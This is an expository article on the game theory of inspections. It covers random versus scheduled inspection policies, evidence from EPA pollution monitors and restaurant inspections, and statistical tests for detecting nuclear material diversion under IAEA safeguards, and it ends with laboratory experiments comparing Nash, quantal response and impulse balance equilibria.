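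The Nash equilibrium has the same patrol schedule, because only those probabilities make A and B equally attractive to the attacker. However, the attacker chooses A only 80% of the time, which makes the defender indifferent about where to send the patrol. The defender then loses 4 points instead of 1.7. Commitment changes the attacker's behavior but not the patrol schedule, just as the employer inspected about 40% of the time with or without a promise.

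Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a defender's best policy under commitment is also a Nash equilibrium policy in a large class of security games. The main condition is that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. A defender often can't tell whether attackers have been watching the patrols, but under this condition the same schedule is right in both cases. The result can fail if an attacker can strike several targets at once.

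In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program written by a group led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California. It scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assigned dog patrols to terminals. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether the schedules deterred any.

Fare inspections on the Los Angeles transit system tested such schedules in practice more often. Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues reported in 2014 that officers kept stopping to deal with fare evaders and missed their scheduled trains. This made a fixed schedule useless for the rest of the shift, so the researchers wrote a program that gave officers a new route after each delay.

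## Should inspections be scheduled or come as a surprise?

An inspector who checks the same people year after year must decide whether to announce the date of the next inspection. A published date is easy for both sides to plan around, and everyone can see whether the inspector kept it. But it also lets people break the rule safely on other days, just as a worker who learns each morning whether the employer will inspect can shirk on days without an inspection.

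### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county's air contains too much particulate matter, such as fine dust and soot. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Because measuring the particles takes a lot of manual work, many sites run their monitors only one day in six, which saves about $20,000 a year per site. The EPA publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

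Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure particles on the days when monitors were off. At 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six between 2001 and 2013, he found 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day. When a monitor at one of these one-in-six sites shut down for good, the gap closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days and not simply moving their emissions to other days.

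The gap was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero when they had been far below it. Factories don't usually have last month's readings, so Zou suspected that local governments were helping to coordinate the response. Many local governments issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 cities and other areas, these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day.

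At sites that monitored one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, so doubling the frequency may remove most of the problem. Local governments could also affect the readings by turning monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, test for this by checking whether monitors tend to shut down on days when the county has issued an air quality warning.

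### An hour's warning in a restaurant

Health inspectors in Las Vegas don't announce their visits, but they often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip. Only the first restaurant is taken by surprise. The others are inspected an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrives.

*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares different inspections of the same restaurant, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. When a restaurant was inspected first, and so by surprise, it received 21% more demerits and was cited for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. Violations that staff can stop after a quick reminder, such as not washing their hands, were 26% more common in these surprise inspections, while those that take longer to fix, such as faulty refrigeration or pests, were only 5% more common.

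Inspectors might find fewer violations later in a visit because they are tired or because they start with the restaurants they suspect. Neither explanation would easily account for why the difference is concentrated in violations that staff can fix quickly. The results also changed little when Makofske looked only at inspections near the start of a shift or controlled for each restaurant's previous score.

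Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found smaller effects in Los Angeles County, where surprise inspections detected 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious ones. The Los Angeles records gave only the date of each inspection, so he couldn't tell which restaurant in a building was inspected first. He therefore counted some surprise inspections as expected, and the true effect was probably larger. He suggests sending several inspectors to large buildings at once to catch more restaurants unprepared.

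### How long good work lasts

Staff can start washing their hands as soon as an inspector arrives, but repairing a refrigerator takes longer, and the repair lasts longer. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models this persistence with an inspectee who can't be fined but cares about its reputation.

Suppose a school earns 100 points a year if parents are sure that it is good, nothing if they are sure that it is bad, and an amount proportional to the probability that it is good if they are unsure. Parents learn the truth only from inspections. About once a year, something resets the school's quality, such as the departure of several teachers. If the school is making an effort at the time, its new quality is good with probability 80%. If it is not, its new quality is bad. The effort costs 32 points a year, and the school discounts future earnings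 by 10% a year.

An inspection that finds the school good is worth 91 points more to it than one that finds it bad. If an inspection were always imminent, effort would therefore bring in 0.8 × 91 = 73 points a year. A later inspection gives the school less reason to work now, because the school discounts the future and another reset may come before the inspector does. An inspection *t* years away provides only e^(−1.1*t*) of the incentive of an immediate one. Effort uses up 44% of the 73 points it can bring in, so the school works only if e^(−1.1*t*) is at least 0.44, which requires the next inspection to be no more than nine months away.

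If inspections came once a year, the school would do nothing for three months after each one and then work until the next. Inspections every nine months would keep it working all the time. But the incentive would be only just strong enough right after an inspection and stronger than necessary the rest of the time.

Random inspections avoid this waste. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an inspection comes now, given that it has not come yet. If it is constant at *m* a year, the school always faces the same expected wait, and the incentive is always *m*/(*m* + 1.1) of that from an immediate inspection. Setting this equal to 0.44 gives

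*m* = 1.1 × 0.44/(1 − 0.44) = 0.86

or about 7% a month. Inspections then come every 14 months on average instead of every nine. Varas and colleagues proved that a constant hazard rate is the cheapest policy for a regulator who cares only about keeping the school working.

### When the inspector also wants to learn

A regulator may also value the information itself, because parents who know which schools are good can make better choices. Right after an inspection the regulator has nothing new to learn, but uncertainty then grows, quickly at first and more slowly later. If the school needed no incentive to work, the regulator would do best to inspect at fixed intervals, waiting each time until a new result was worth its cost.

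When both incentives and information matter, the best policy can combine the two. It starts with an inspection holiday, during which the regulator leaves recently inspected schools alone. At the end of the holiday, the regulator inspects some of the schools at once and moves the rest into a pool, where each faces a constant 7% chance of inspection a month. For the school in the example, these policies all give just enough incentive to work right after an inspection:

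| Holiday after each inspection | Schools inspected when it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 13.9 months |
| 3 months | 25% | 13.4 months |
| 6 months | 58% | 11.9 months |
| 9 months | all | 9.0 months |

A short holiday requires only slightly more frequent inspections, but a long one requires many more. When the holiday reaches nine months, the policy becomes a fixed schedule.

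Varas and colleagues found that scheduled inspections are best when inspections are cheap, because the regulator then inspects often enough to gather information that the school already has reason to work. Random inspections are better when inspections are expensive, when effort is burdensome for the school, or when quality changes quickly. This last condition fits the restaurant evidence, since hands stay clean only for minutes and a known inspection date would give restaurants little reason to wash them on other days.

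They also compare their theory with existing practice. In the United States, restaurant hygiene inspections are random, while aircraft undergo checks after a set number of flight hours. The fixed schedule for aircraft fits the theory if finding faults matters more than motivating the airline. However, airlines also have to take aircraft out of service for checks, which is easier to arrange on a known date. Britain inspected schools rated inadequate every two years and outstanding ones every five. In the model, this can happen if information about bad schools is more valuable. The longer interval could also be a reward for good schools, a possibility the model leaves out.

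### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The school can neglect its work after an inspection and still be good by the next one. In other jobs, working hard just before an inspection doesn't help because the inspection can uncover past shirking, as when an auditor checks how a company spent an investor's money. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result about inspectors who can commit to a policy in this setting. Random inspections give the best incentives if the agent's task is to avoid a breakdown, and scheduled inspections if it is to achieve a breakthrough.

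Suppose a researcher receives 10 points a year until a project ends. Working produces a breakthrough at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a breakthrough ends the project. Idling never produces one. Idling is no more pleasant than working, so the only reason to idle is to prolong the funding. An inspection reveals any idling since the project began, and if there has been any, the funder cancels the project.

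A payment *t* years from now is worth less to the researcher than one today because of the usual 10% discount and because the project may have ended by then. The *effective discount factor*, which combines the two, is e^(−0.4*t*) for a researcher who works and e^(−0.1*t*) for one who idles. Working is therefore worth 10/0.4 = 25 points in total, and idling without inspections is worth 10/0.1 = 100. The funder pays for an inspection only if the project is still running, so she should discount the cost of future inspections at the rate for a researcher who works.

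If the funder inspects every *T* years, a researcher who idles until the next inspection earns 100(1 − e^(−0.1*T*)) points, which equals 25 when *T* is 2.9 years. By then, 58% of honest researchers have had a breakthrough and don't need an inspection, while all the idlers are still there to be inspected. Random inspections would have to come at a rate of 0.3 a year to keep the payoff from idling at 25 points. Many would come early, when most honest researchers are still working, so they would cost the funder more.

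The opposite happens when shirking shortens the relationship. Suppose a bank earns 10 points a year by lending carefully and 60 by lending recklessly, but a reckless bank fails at a rate of 0.3 a year. Careful lending is then worth 10/0.1 = 100 points and reckless lending 60/(0.1 + 0.3) = 150. Inspections every 2.7 years are just enough to keep the bank careful. More than half of reckless banks would fail before then, so a distant inspection is a weak threat. Random inspections at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, have the same effect because they reduce the value of reckless lending to 60/(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 100 points.

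Under a constant hazard rate, a bank never knows that it is safe from inspection for a long time. The regulator might want to spread the dates out further, so that an inspection comes either very soon or very late, but a bank that got through the early period without one would then know it was safe for a long time.

The table adds a third case, in which shirking doesn't affect how long the relationship lasts and is worth 15 points a year instead of 10. Each inspection costs 10 points, and the total costs are discounted and account for projects that end early.

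| | Scheduled inspections | Total cost | Random inspections, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher seeking a breakthrough | every 2.9 years | 4.6 | every 3.3 years | 7.5 |
| Bank avoiding failure | every 2.7 years | 31.6 | every 5 years | 20 |
| Neither | every 11 years | 5 | every 20 years | 5 |

In the last row, random inspections are rarer on average, but some come early, when they add more to the total cost, so the two policies cost the same and both are optimal. This tie weakens the usual case for surprise, which has no advantage in itself when neglect leaves a permanent record. In the school example, random inspections were cheaper because the school could make up for past neglect before a known date. They are also the natural choice in models such as Lazear's, where an inspection shows only current conduct.

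Inspections may also miss shirking, because evidence takes time to build up. An inspector who found nothing last month will probably find nothing today, which is a new reason to space inspections out. Scheduled inspections are then best for the researcher and also for jobs in which work prevents only a few breakdowns. If work prevents many breakdowns, the best policy looks like the one for schools. Suppose reckless lending takes six months on average to leave evidence behind. The regulator should then leave the bank alone for about a year after each inspection, inspect with probability 21% when the year ends, and if it doesn't inspect then, do so at a rate of about 2% a month afterward. If a short period of good behavior could erase the evidence, as when students cram for an exam, random inspections would be best.

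### When the inspector cannot promise a surprise

These policies all assume that the inspector keeps to the plan. Like the taxpayer who can't check a promised audit rate, a school that faces random inspections can't easily tell whether the inspector has stopped trying. But if an inspector misses a scheduled date, the school knows at once.

Achim and Knoepfle studied an inspector who can't commit to an inspection plan and a firm that reports its own violations. The firm may break the rules even when it tries to comply, and it knows immediately when it has. They proved that this inspector gains nothing from random dates. She would randomize only if all the possible dates were equally good for her, so she might as well pick one and tell the firm.

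Suppose the firm's compliance resets about once a year. With effort, which costs 8 points a year, the firm is compliant after a reset with probability 80%, and without effort never. The firm discounts the future by 10% a year, and the heaviest punishment available costs it 210 points. The best arrangement without commitment then works as follows:

- If the firm reports that it is compliant, the inspector comes after 21 months without a reported violation.
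- If the firm reports a violation, inspections stop until it is compliant again. It pays 15 points a year in the meantime, plus a one-off fine that depends on how long it has been since the last inspection or violation. The one-off fine is 9 points after six months, 23 after a year and 60 just before an inspection is due.
- If an inspection shows that the firm lied, it receives the heaviest punishment.

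The one-off fine has to grow because a firm might otherwise hide a violation and hope to fix it before the inspector arrives. The inspector never catches a firm lying, but she still visits, because a firm that saw her miss a scheduled visit would conclude that it was not being monitored and stop making an effort.

An inspector who could commit to random dates would need far fewer inspections. In the example, a rate of 0.11 a year would be enough, or one inspection per nine years of compliance. Achim and Knoepfle proved that random inspections are always cheaper than the schedule in their model. The difference in cost becomes enormous if compliance changes very quickly, because the schedule then requires almost continuous inspection. Honest reports also tell the regulator the firm's condition, so the need for information that favored schedules for schools doesn't apply here.

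Like this arrangement, the EPA's self-reporting program reduces penalties for firms that find and disclose their own violations. But self-reporting can be dangerous without enough inspections. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the aviation regulator.

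Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. One is to separate the decision to inspect from the cost of inspecting, as in German banking supervision, where the central bank carries out audits that other authorities schedule. The other is to inspect a fixed share of many firms and publish the results. The EPA's public database, for example, listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

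### Choosing what to look for

In the models so far, the inspector chooses only when to carry out an inspection that reveals a particular fact. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) lets an employer choose the evidence as well. The employer pays a fixed wage and can motivate the worker only by threatening dismissal. She can look for any kind of sign that the worker is shirking, but more reliable signs cost more to obtain.

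Wong proved that the employer should look for a rare warning sign and dismiss the worker the first time it appears. The sign need not be conclusive, so some honest workers lose their jobs. The worker's incentive depends on how much shirking raises the risk of dismissal. If effort lowers the worker's payoff by 8 points a year and the job is worth 40 points to the worker, shirking has to raise the rate of dismissal by 0.2 a year to be deterred. If the job is worth 80 points, 0.1 is enough.

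The employer makes signs of the worker's effort rarer and more reliable over time, so the job becomes more valuable the longer the worker keeps it. Dismissal then becomes a stronger threat, and she can watch less often. Frequent signs would also help the worker choose when to shirk, because each one reveals how secure the job is. The signs become rare so quickly that some workers are never dismissed. If the employer can also reward a worker by no longer requiring effort, the best scheme begins with a trial period. In some versions, the trial always ends in either dismissal or tenure.

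Wong points to a 1981 study by Jacob Mincer and Boyan Jovanovic, which found that workers become less likely to leave or lose a job the longer they have held it. The finding is only weak evidence that employers monitor in this way, because other theories predict the same thing. For example, workers who find a job that suits them have less reason to move.

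## What changes when an inspection can be wrong?

Most of the inspectors so far, unlike Wong's employer, always found out whether a violation had occurred when they inspected. Real inspections miss some violations and sometimes flag people who kept the rules. The *detection probability* *d* is the chance that an inspection flags a real violation, and the *false-alarm probability* *a* is the chance that it flags someone who complied.

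Suppose that a wrongly accused inspectee pays the same penalty *p* as a violator, and that the inspector loses *e* from the false accusation, net of anything collected. For the employer with the 20-point wage, *e* might be 10, because she saves the wage but loses 30 points when the worker complains and quits.

### The two rates with errors

If the inspector checks with probability *y*, violating brings the inspectee *g* − *ydp* on average. Complying now has a cost too, −*yap*. The two are equal when

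*y* = *g*/((*d* − *a*)*p*)

An inspection brings in *dr* on average if the inspectee violated and costs *ae* if not, besides its price *k*. If the violation rate is *x*, the inspector is indifferent when *xdr* = *k* + (1 − *x*)*ae*, which gives

*x* = (*k* + *ae*)/(*dr* + *ae*)

With *d* = 1 and *a* = 0, these are the formulas for error-free inspections. The employer's numbers were *g* = 8, *p* = *r* = 20 and *k* = 5:

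| Quality of an inspection | Inspection | Shirking | Employer's payoff | Employer's payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40% | 25% | 25 | 38 |
| *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0 | 50% | 31.25% | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.1, *e* = 10 | 57.1% | 35.3% | 18.8 | 36.6 |

When inspections can miss violations, each one deters less, so the employer has to inspect more often to keep the worker indifferent between working and shirking. Each inspection also earns her less, so she inspects only if there is more shirking. False alarms further weaken deterrence and reduce her gain from inspecting, and an honest worker's average payoff drops from 12 points to 10.9. Even if inspections were free, 5.9% of workers would shirk, because at any lower rate false accusations would cost the employer more than she gains from catching shirkers.

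The result depends on who bears the cost of a mistake. If the employer could keep a wrongly accused worker's wage without any trouble, *e* would be −20 and shirking would fall to 21%. This is lower than with perfect inspections because false accusations would help pay for the checks.

### Accuracy or more inspections?

An employer who decides day by day whether to inspect has to reduce shirking by making each inspection cheaper or more accurate, rather than by resolving to inspect more. Without false alarms the shirking rate is *k*/(*dr*), so raising the detection probability *d* from 0.8 to 1 reduces shirking as much as cutting the price of an inspection *k* from 5 points to 4. The employer should be willing to pay up to 6.25 points for a perfect inspection to replace a 5-point one that misses a fifth of shirkers, and up to 7.1 if the 5-point inspection also accuses a tenth of honest workers.

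Repeating a poor check is a bad substitute for a better one. If every inspection consisted of two independent checks at 5 points each, it would catch 96% of shirkers, but shirking would rise to 52% because the second check costs as much as the first and finds only a fifth as many shirkers.

Frequent inspections are more useful to an employer who can commit. She only needs to keep *y*(*d* − *a*) at 0.4 or above, so she can make up for inaccurate inspections by inspecting more often, and errors lower her payoff by at most 1.4 points a day in the table. She can do this only until she is inspecting every day. If inspections catch 60% of shirkers and accuse 25% of honest workers, *d* − *a* is only 0.35, and the worker shirks even under daily inspection.

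Sometimes an inspector can raise the detection probability by spending more time on one inspectee. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Avenhaus and Kilgour found that the best way to divide time between two inspectees follows the same logic as police crackdowns. The inspector should spread the time if each extra hour adds less to the detection probability than the one before, and spend it all on one inspectee chosen at random if each extra hour adds more.

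### A statistical test with an opponent

Inspectors usually have some control over *d* and *a*, because they decide how suspicious a result must be before they raise an alarm. A stricter standard of proof lowers both probabilities. In statistics this is a hypothesis test, in which the inspector assumes that the inspectee complied and rejects that assumption if the data would be too unlikely under compliance. In the framework of Avenhaus and colleagues, the inspector chooses the test, and the inspectee chooses whether to violate and how to arrange the violation so that the data look consistent with compliance.

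The game can be solved in two steps, because a test affects the players' average payoffs only through the detection probability *d* and the false-alarm rate *a*. Once the inspector has chosen *a* and the inspectee has decided to violate, the inspectee wants *d* as low as possible and the inspector wants it as high as possible, whatever a missed or detected violation is worth to each of them. This is a zero-sum game over *d*, and its solution depends only on the distribution of measurement errors. Solving it for every false-alarm rate gives a curve *d*(*a*), the highest detection probability the inspector can guarantee at each rate.

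In the other half of the game, the inspector picks a point on this curve and the inspectee decides whether to violate. This half is not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts both sides. Only this half requires putting a value on a missed violation, so engineers can design the test without settling that political question.

### What inspectors measure in a plutonium plant

The framework grew out of nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, as the stock at the start of a period plus what came in, minus what went out and the stock at the end. If a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and ends with 57 kg, its MUF is 3 kg.

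For things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, measurement error makes it positive in some years and negative in others. The glossary lists expected standard deviations for this error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for extracting plutonium from spent fuel.

A diversion shifts the average MUF from zero to the amount taken, *M*. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the MUF and the inspector raises an alarm when it exceeds *zσ*, the detection probability is

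*d* = Φ(*M*/*σ* − *z*)

where Φ(*u*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *u*. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires *z* = 1.645.

The agency plans for the diversion of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. An advisory group proposed numbers for this and the other detection goals in 1977, as provisional guidelines and not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. With an error of 1%, the chance of noticing 8 kg missing over a year depends heavily on the size of the plant:

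| Plutonium handled in a year | Standard deviation of MUF | Detection probability at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 243 kg | 2.4 kg | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 64% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

In the largest plant, checking the balance is hardly better than raising an alarm at random one year in twenty. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to these statistics, likewise describes accountancy as a search for a shift in the average, which is hard to see when it is small compared with the error. This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

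### Taking it slowly or all at once

The state can take 8 kg at once, which the IAEA calls an *abrupt diversion*, or a little at a time, a *protracted diversion*. Suppose the 400 kg plant draws up a balance every half-year. The inspector then has two MUFs with related errors, because the mid-year stock ends one balance and begins the next. If the operator measures that stock too high, the first MUF comes out too low and the second too high by the same amount. If each half-year MUF has a standard deviation of 4.5 kg and the correlation between them is −0.6, the standard deviation for the whole year is about 4 kg.

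One possible test simply adds the two numbers. Another gives the first half-year more weight, and is the best test if the state takes everything in the first half. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their detection probabilities are:

| | 4 kg in each half | 8 kg in the first half | 8 kg in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two MUFs | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Weight the first half more | 56% | 72% | 38% |

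Testing the sum gives a 64% chance of detection however the state divides the diversion. If the state divides it equally, no other test does better. Neither side can therefore gain by changing its plan, so the two plans solve the zero-sum game. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, show that for normally distributed errors and any number of periods, the inspector should look only at the total. The intermediate stock measurements cancel out in the total, so extra stocktaking during the year does not improve detection by year's end.

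### Choosing the false-alarm rate

Suppose a missed diversion is worth 100 points to the state and costs the inspector 100. A detected one costs the state 100 and the inspector 50, since the treaty has failed anyway. A false alarm costs each of them 20. The state is indifferent between diverting and complying when 100(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = −20*a*, or

*d* = 0.5 + 0.1*a*

The inspector has to choose the point where the curve *d*(*a*) meets this line. That point is optimal for the inspector only if the state diverts with a probability *x* at which the gain in detections from a slightly lower alarm threshold would equal the loss from extra false alarms. If *s* is the slope of the curve there, this means 50*xs* = 20(1 − *x*).

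| Standard deviation of MUF | False alarms | Detection | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 55.6% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| 8 kg | 16.9% | 51.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 kg | 2.3% | 50.2% | 5.2% |
| 2 kg | 0.003% | 50.0% | 0.013% |

In the first row the inspector knows nothing and accuses at random, as in a basic inspection game. Better instruments hardly change the detection probability, because the state's payoffs fix it near one half. The inspector uses the extra precision to avoid false alarms. Diversion becomes rare because an alarm is now strong evidence, and the inspector needs little suspicion to act on it. Accuracy is very valuable here, although the number of violations caught would not show it.

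Tsebelis's result that penalties leave violations unchanged does not hold here either. If the state's penalty for a detected diversion rises from 100 points to 200 and the MUF has a standard deviation of 4 kg, the probability of diversion falls from 5.2% to 2.2%. The inspector then needs a detection probability of only a third, and raises the alarm threshold. At the higher threshold, each additional false alarm would add more detection than before, so a smaller risk of diversion is enough to keep the inspector from raising the threshold further.

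A higher penalty can make diversion less likely but undetected diversion more likely. In examples that Avenhaus and Zamir solved numerically, raising the penalty from 0.4 to 2.8 times the value of a successful diversion cut the probability of diversion from 87% to 54%. But the probability of an undetected diversion rose from 12% to 38%, then fell slowly as the penalty rose further. They assumed that any alarm, true or false, causes the inspector a loss 80% as large as a missed diversion does. This assumption explains why diversion is so common in their examples, which are no guide to how often real states cheat.

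Commitment removes the diversions, as it removed shirking in the employer's game. If the inspector announces the alarm threshold and keeps to it, the average loss in the example with a standard deviation of 4 kg falls from 4.3 points to 0.5. Because nobody diverts, every alarm is then false, but the inspector must keep raising them. Avenhaus reports that arms control officials often object to models in which a state that has ratified a treaty might cheat. He replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what a state would gain by deviating.

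### Falsified records

The MUF depends on figures the plant's operator reports, and a state that takes plutonium can also falsify them. Suppose it removes 8 kg and overstates the stock in storage by 5 kg. The MUF is then 3 kg on average, which is within the error of 4 kg. Inspectors therefore measure some of the containers themselves, scale up the differences from the reported figures to the whole store, and correct the MUF accordingly. The corrected figure is the *MUF-D statistic*.

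If the state overstates five of 100 containers by 1 kg each and the inspectors remeasure ten, they have a 58% chance of missing all five, which makes the correction zero. They have a 34% chance of finding one, which they scale up to a correction of 10 kg. The correction never equals the true overstatement of 5 kg. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* points out that falsification increases the spread of these statistics and can make their distribution markedly non-normal, which makes the detection probability harder to estimate.

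The state could instead overstate all 100 containers by 50 grams. An inspector who averages the ten differences and accepts 5% false alarms detects this only 20% of the time if a single comparison has an error of 200 grams, but 94% of the time if the error is 50 grams. The state therefore prefers many small lies if the instruments are rough and a few large ones if they are precise. Extra inspections help much only if the instruments are precise. Remeasuring 20 containers instead of ten raises the chance of finding at least one large lie from 42% to 68% with precise instruments, but raises the chance of detecting the small lies only from 20% to 30% with rough ones.

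### When detection has to be early

A yearly balance may reveal a diversion months after the plutonium has been made into a bomb. The IAEA's standard agreement therefore includes the aim of deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection", which Avenhaus and Krieger take as the inspector's main objective. The agency used to measure itself against two goals, which were to be able to conclude that no significant quantity had gone missing over the balance period, usually a year, and to inspect often enough during the year to rule out an abrupt diversion. The Washington research institute FDD (2017) notes that in practice the agency gave the first goal more weight.

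Avenhaus and Zamir added time to the two-period game by making the inspector lose more, the more material leaves in the first period. The inspector may raise an alarm after either period, and the state may abandon its plan halfway. If timing doesn't matter, the inspector never raises an alarm at mid-year. If it does, the inspector sets a mid-year threshold and the state shifts its diversion toward the second period. In one set of examples, they raised the extra cost of a full first-period diversion from 5% to 60% of the cost of a missed one:

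| | Extra cost of 5% | Extra cost of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-year alarm threshold, in significant quantities | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of the diversion taken in the first period | 50% | 32% |
| False alarms | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Detection | 38.7% | 40.4% |
| Diversion | 60.8% | 59.0% |

Both sides revise their plans a good deal, but the probabilities of diversion and detection barely change. The state never abandons a diversion in these equilibria, although it could.

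In a series of inspections with no fixed end, the two error probabilities are much less meaningful, because an inspector who keeps testing will eventually raise a false alarm. Avenhaus and Okada showed that, if the players discount the future, it is enough to describe a test by the average time until an alarm when the inspectee complies, which should be long, and the average time when it violates, which should be short.

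## Do people in laboratory experiments behave as the theory predicts?

The previous sections assume that inspectors and inspectees both respond exactly to each other's payoffs. Researchers can rarely test this with field data, because they cannot observe what a thief gains from a theft or what a catch is worth to a police officer. In a laboratory, experimenters can set *g*, *p*, *k* and *r*, pay people according to their choices and record what both sides do.

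### Theft in a Leipzig laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction that harsher penalties reduce inspections but not crime. Their 196 participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. A computer then made half of them citizens and half inspectors for all 30 rounds, and formed new groups of two citizens and two inspectors each round. Each citizen could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one citizen, and earned 10 for uncovering a theft. After each round, inspectors learned whether their citizen had stolen, and citizens learned what their inspector and the other citizen had done.

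Only the penalty changed during a session. It was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15, and half of the sessions began with the harsher penalty. In equilibrium, the harsher penalty should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%.

Horne and Rauhut (2010), in *Using Laboratory Experiments to Study Law and Crime*, report that when the penalty went up, theft dropped from 60% to 40% and inspections from 54% to 36%. In the sessions that began with the harsh penalty, both rates were higher throughout, but they were again lower under the harsh penalty than under the light one. In the middle half of those rounds, theft was between 44% and 52% under the harsh penalty and between 64% and 72% under the light one. Inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than he would expect. Thieves stole less, as Becker would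 expect.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran a companion experiment with 200 participants in which he varied the inspector's reward. In theory, a larger reward should reduce crime and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Crime fell as predicted, from 47% to 38%, but inspections rose from 39% to 60%. Rauhut calls the effect of a player's payoffs on the opponent's behavior the "strategic" incentive effect and their effect on the player's own behavior the "own" incentive effect. Only the strategic effect should occur in equilibrium, but both effects appeared in both experiments. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, ran a pilot experiment on a three-player inspection game and likewise found that behavior matched the equilibrium only in its general direction and for the group as a whole.

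Inspectors in Rauhut's experiments met new citizens each round, so they could not commit to a policy. The fall in crime therefore doesn't contradict Andreozzi's warning that bounties can increase crime when police set their policy in advance.

### Why people respond to their own payoffs

In the Leipzig sessions, the action that earned more on average was the more common one for both citizens and inspectors, under both penalties, but a large minority chose the other. With a penalty of 6 points and a 54% chance of inspection, theft gained 5 − 0.54 × 6 = 1.8 points on average, yet 40% of citizens didn't steal. With a penalty of 25 points and a 36% chance of inspection, theft lost 4 points on average, yet 40% did steal. Inspecting gained 1 point on average under the lighter penalty, yet inspectors didn't check 46% of the time. It lost 1 point under the harsher one, yet they checked 36% of the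 time.

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this pattern into an equilibrium in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people choose the better action more often but not always, and the larger the difference in payoffs, the less often they choose the worse one. Each player also correctly expects the other's mistakes. In the most common version, the two rates satisfy

ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *λ*(*g* − *yp*)

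ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *λ*(*xr* − *k*)

The brackets contain the average advantage of violating and of inspecting, as in the basic game. The number *λ* measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. If *λ* is zero, everyone chooses either action with equal probability, and as it grows the rates approach the Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium both brackets must be zero, so the penalty *p* can affect only *y*. In this model the first bracket can differ from zero, so a harsher penalty lowers *x* as well.

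*Impulse balance equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten and colleagues developed, starts from regret. After each round, players compare what they earned with what the other action would have earned, and any shortfall is an impulse to switch. The rates settle where the impulses in the two directions balance. Losses, meaning anything below what a player could have guaranteed, count double. An honest citizen whom nobody inspected regrets missing *g*, and a thief whom an inspector caught regrets losing *p* − *g*, so for citizens

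(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*g* = 2*xy*(*p* − *g*)

An inspector who missed a theft regrets losing *r* − *k*, and one who checked an honest citizen regrets wasting *k*, so for inspectors

*x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *k*) = 2(1 − *x*)*yk*

For the Leipzig payoffs, leaving out the victims' losses, the three kinds of equilibrium compare with the sessions that began with the light penalty as follows:

| | Theft, light penalty | Inspection, light penalty | Theft, harsh penalty | Inspection, harsh penalty |
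|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| Quantal response, *λ* = 0.2 | 59% | 54% | 28% | 39% |
| Impulse balance | 69% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| What participants did | 60% | 54% | 40% | 36% |

Quantal response and impulse balance both predict less theft under the harsher penalty, but they exaggerate the drop. They also predict less crime and more inspections when the inspector's reward rises, as Rauhut found. Quantal response comes closer overall, but unlike impulse balance it has an adjustable parameter, and a value of 0.2 suits these data.

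Other experiments don't clearly favor any one alternative to Nash equilibrium. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared several equilibrium concepts on twelve games that have only mixed equilibria, and ranked impulse balance first. In 2011, Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected errors in that analysis and found that Nash equilibrium fit the data worst and that the alternatives did about equally well.

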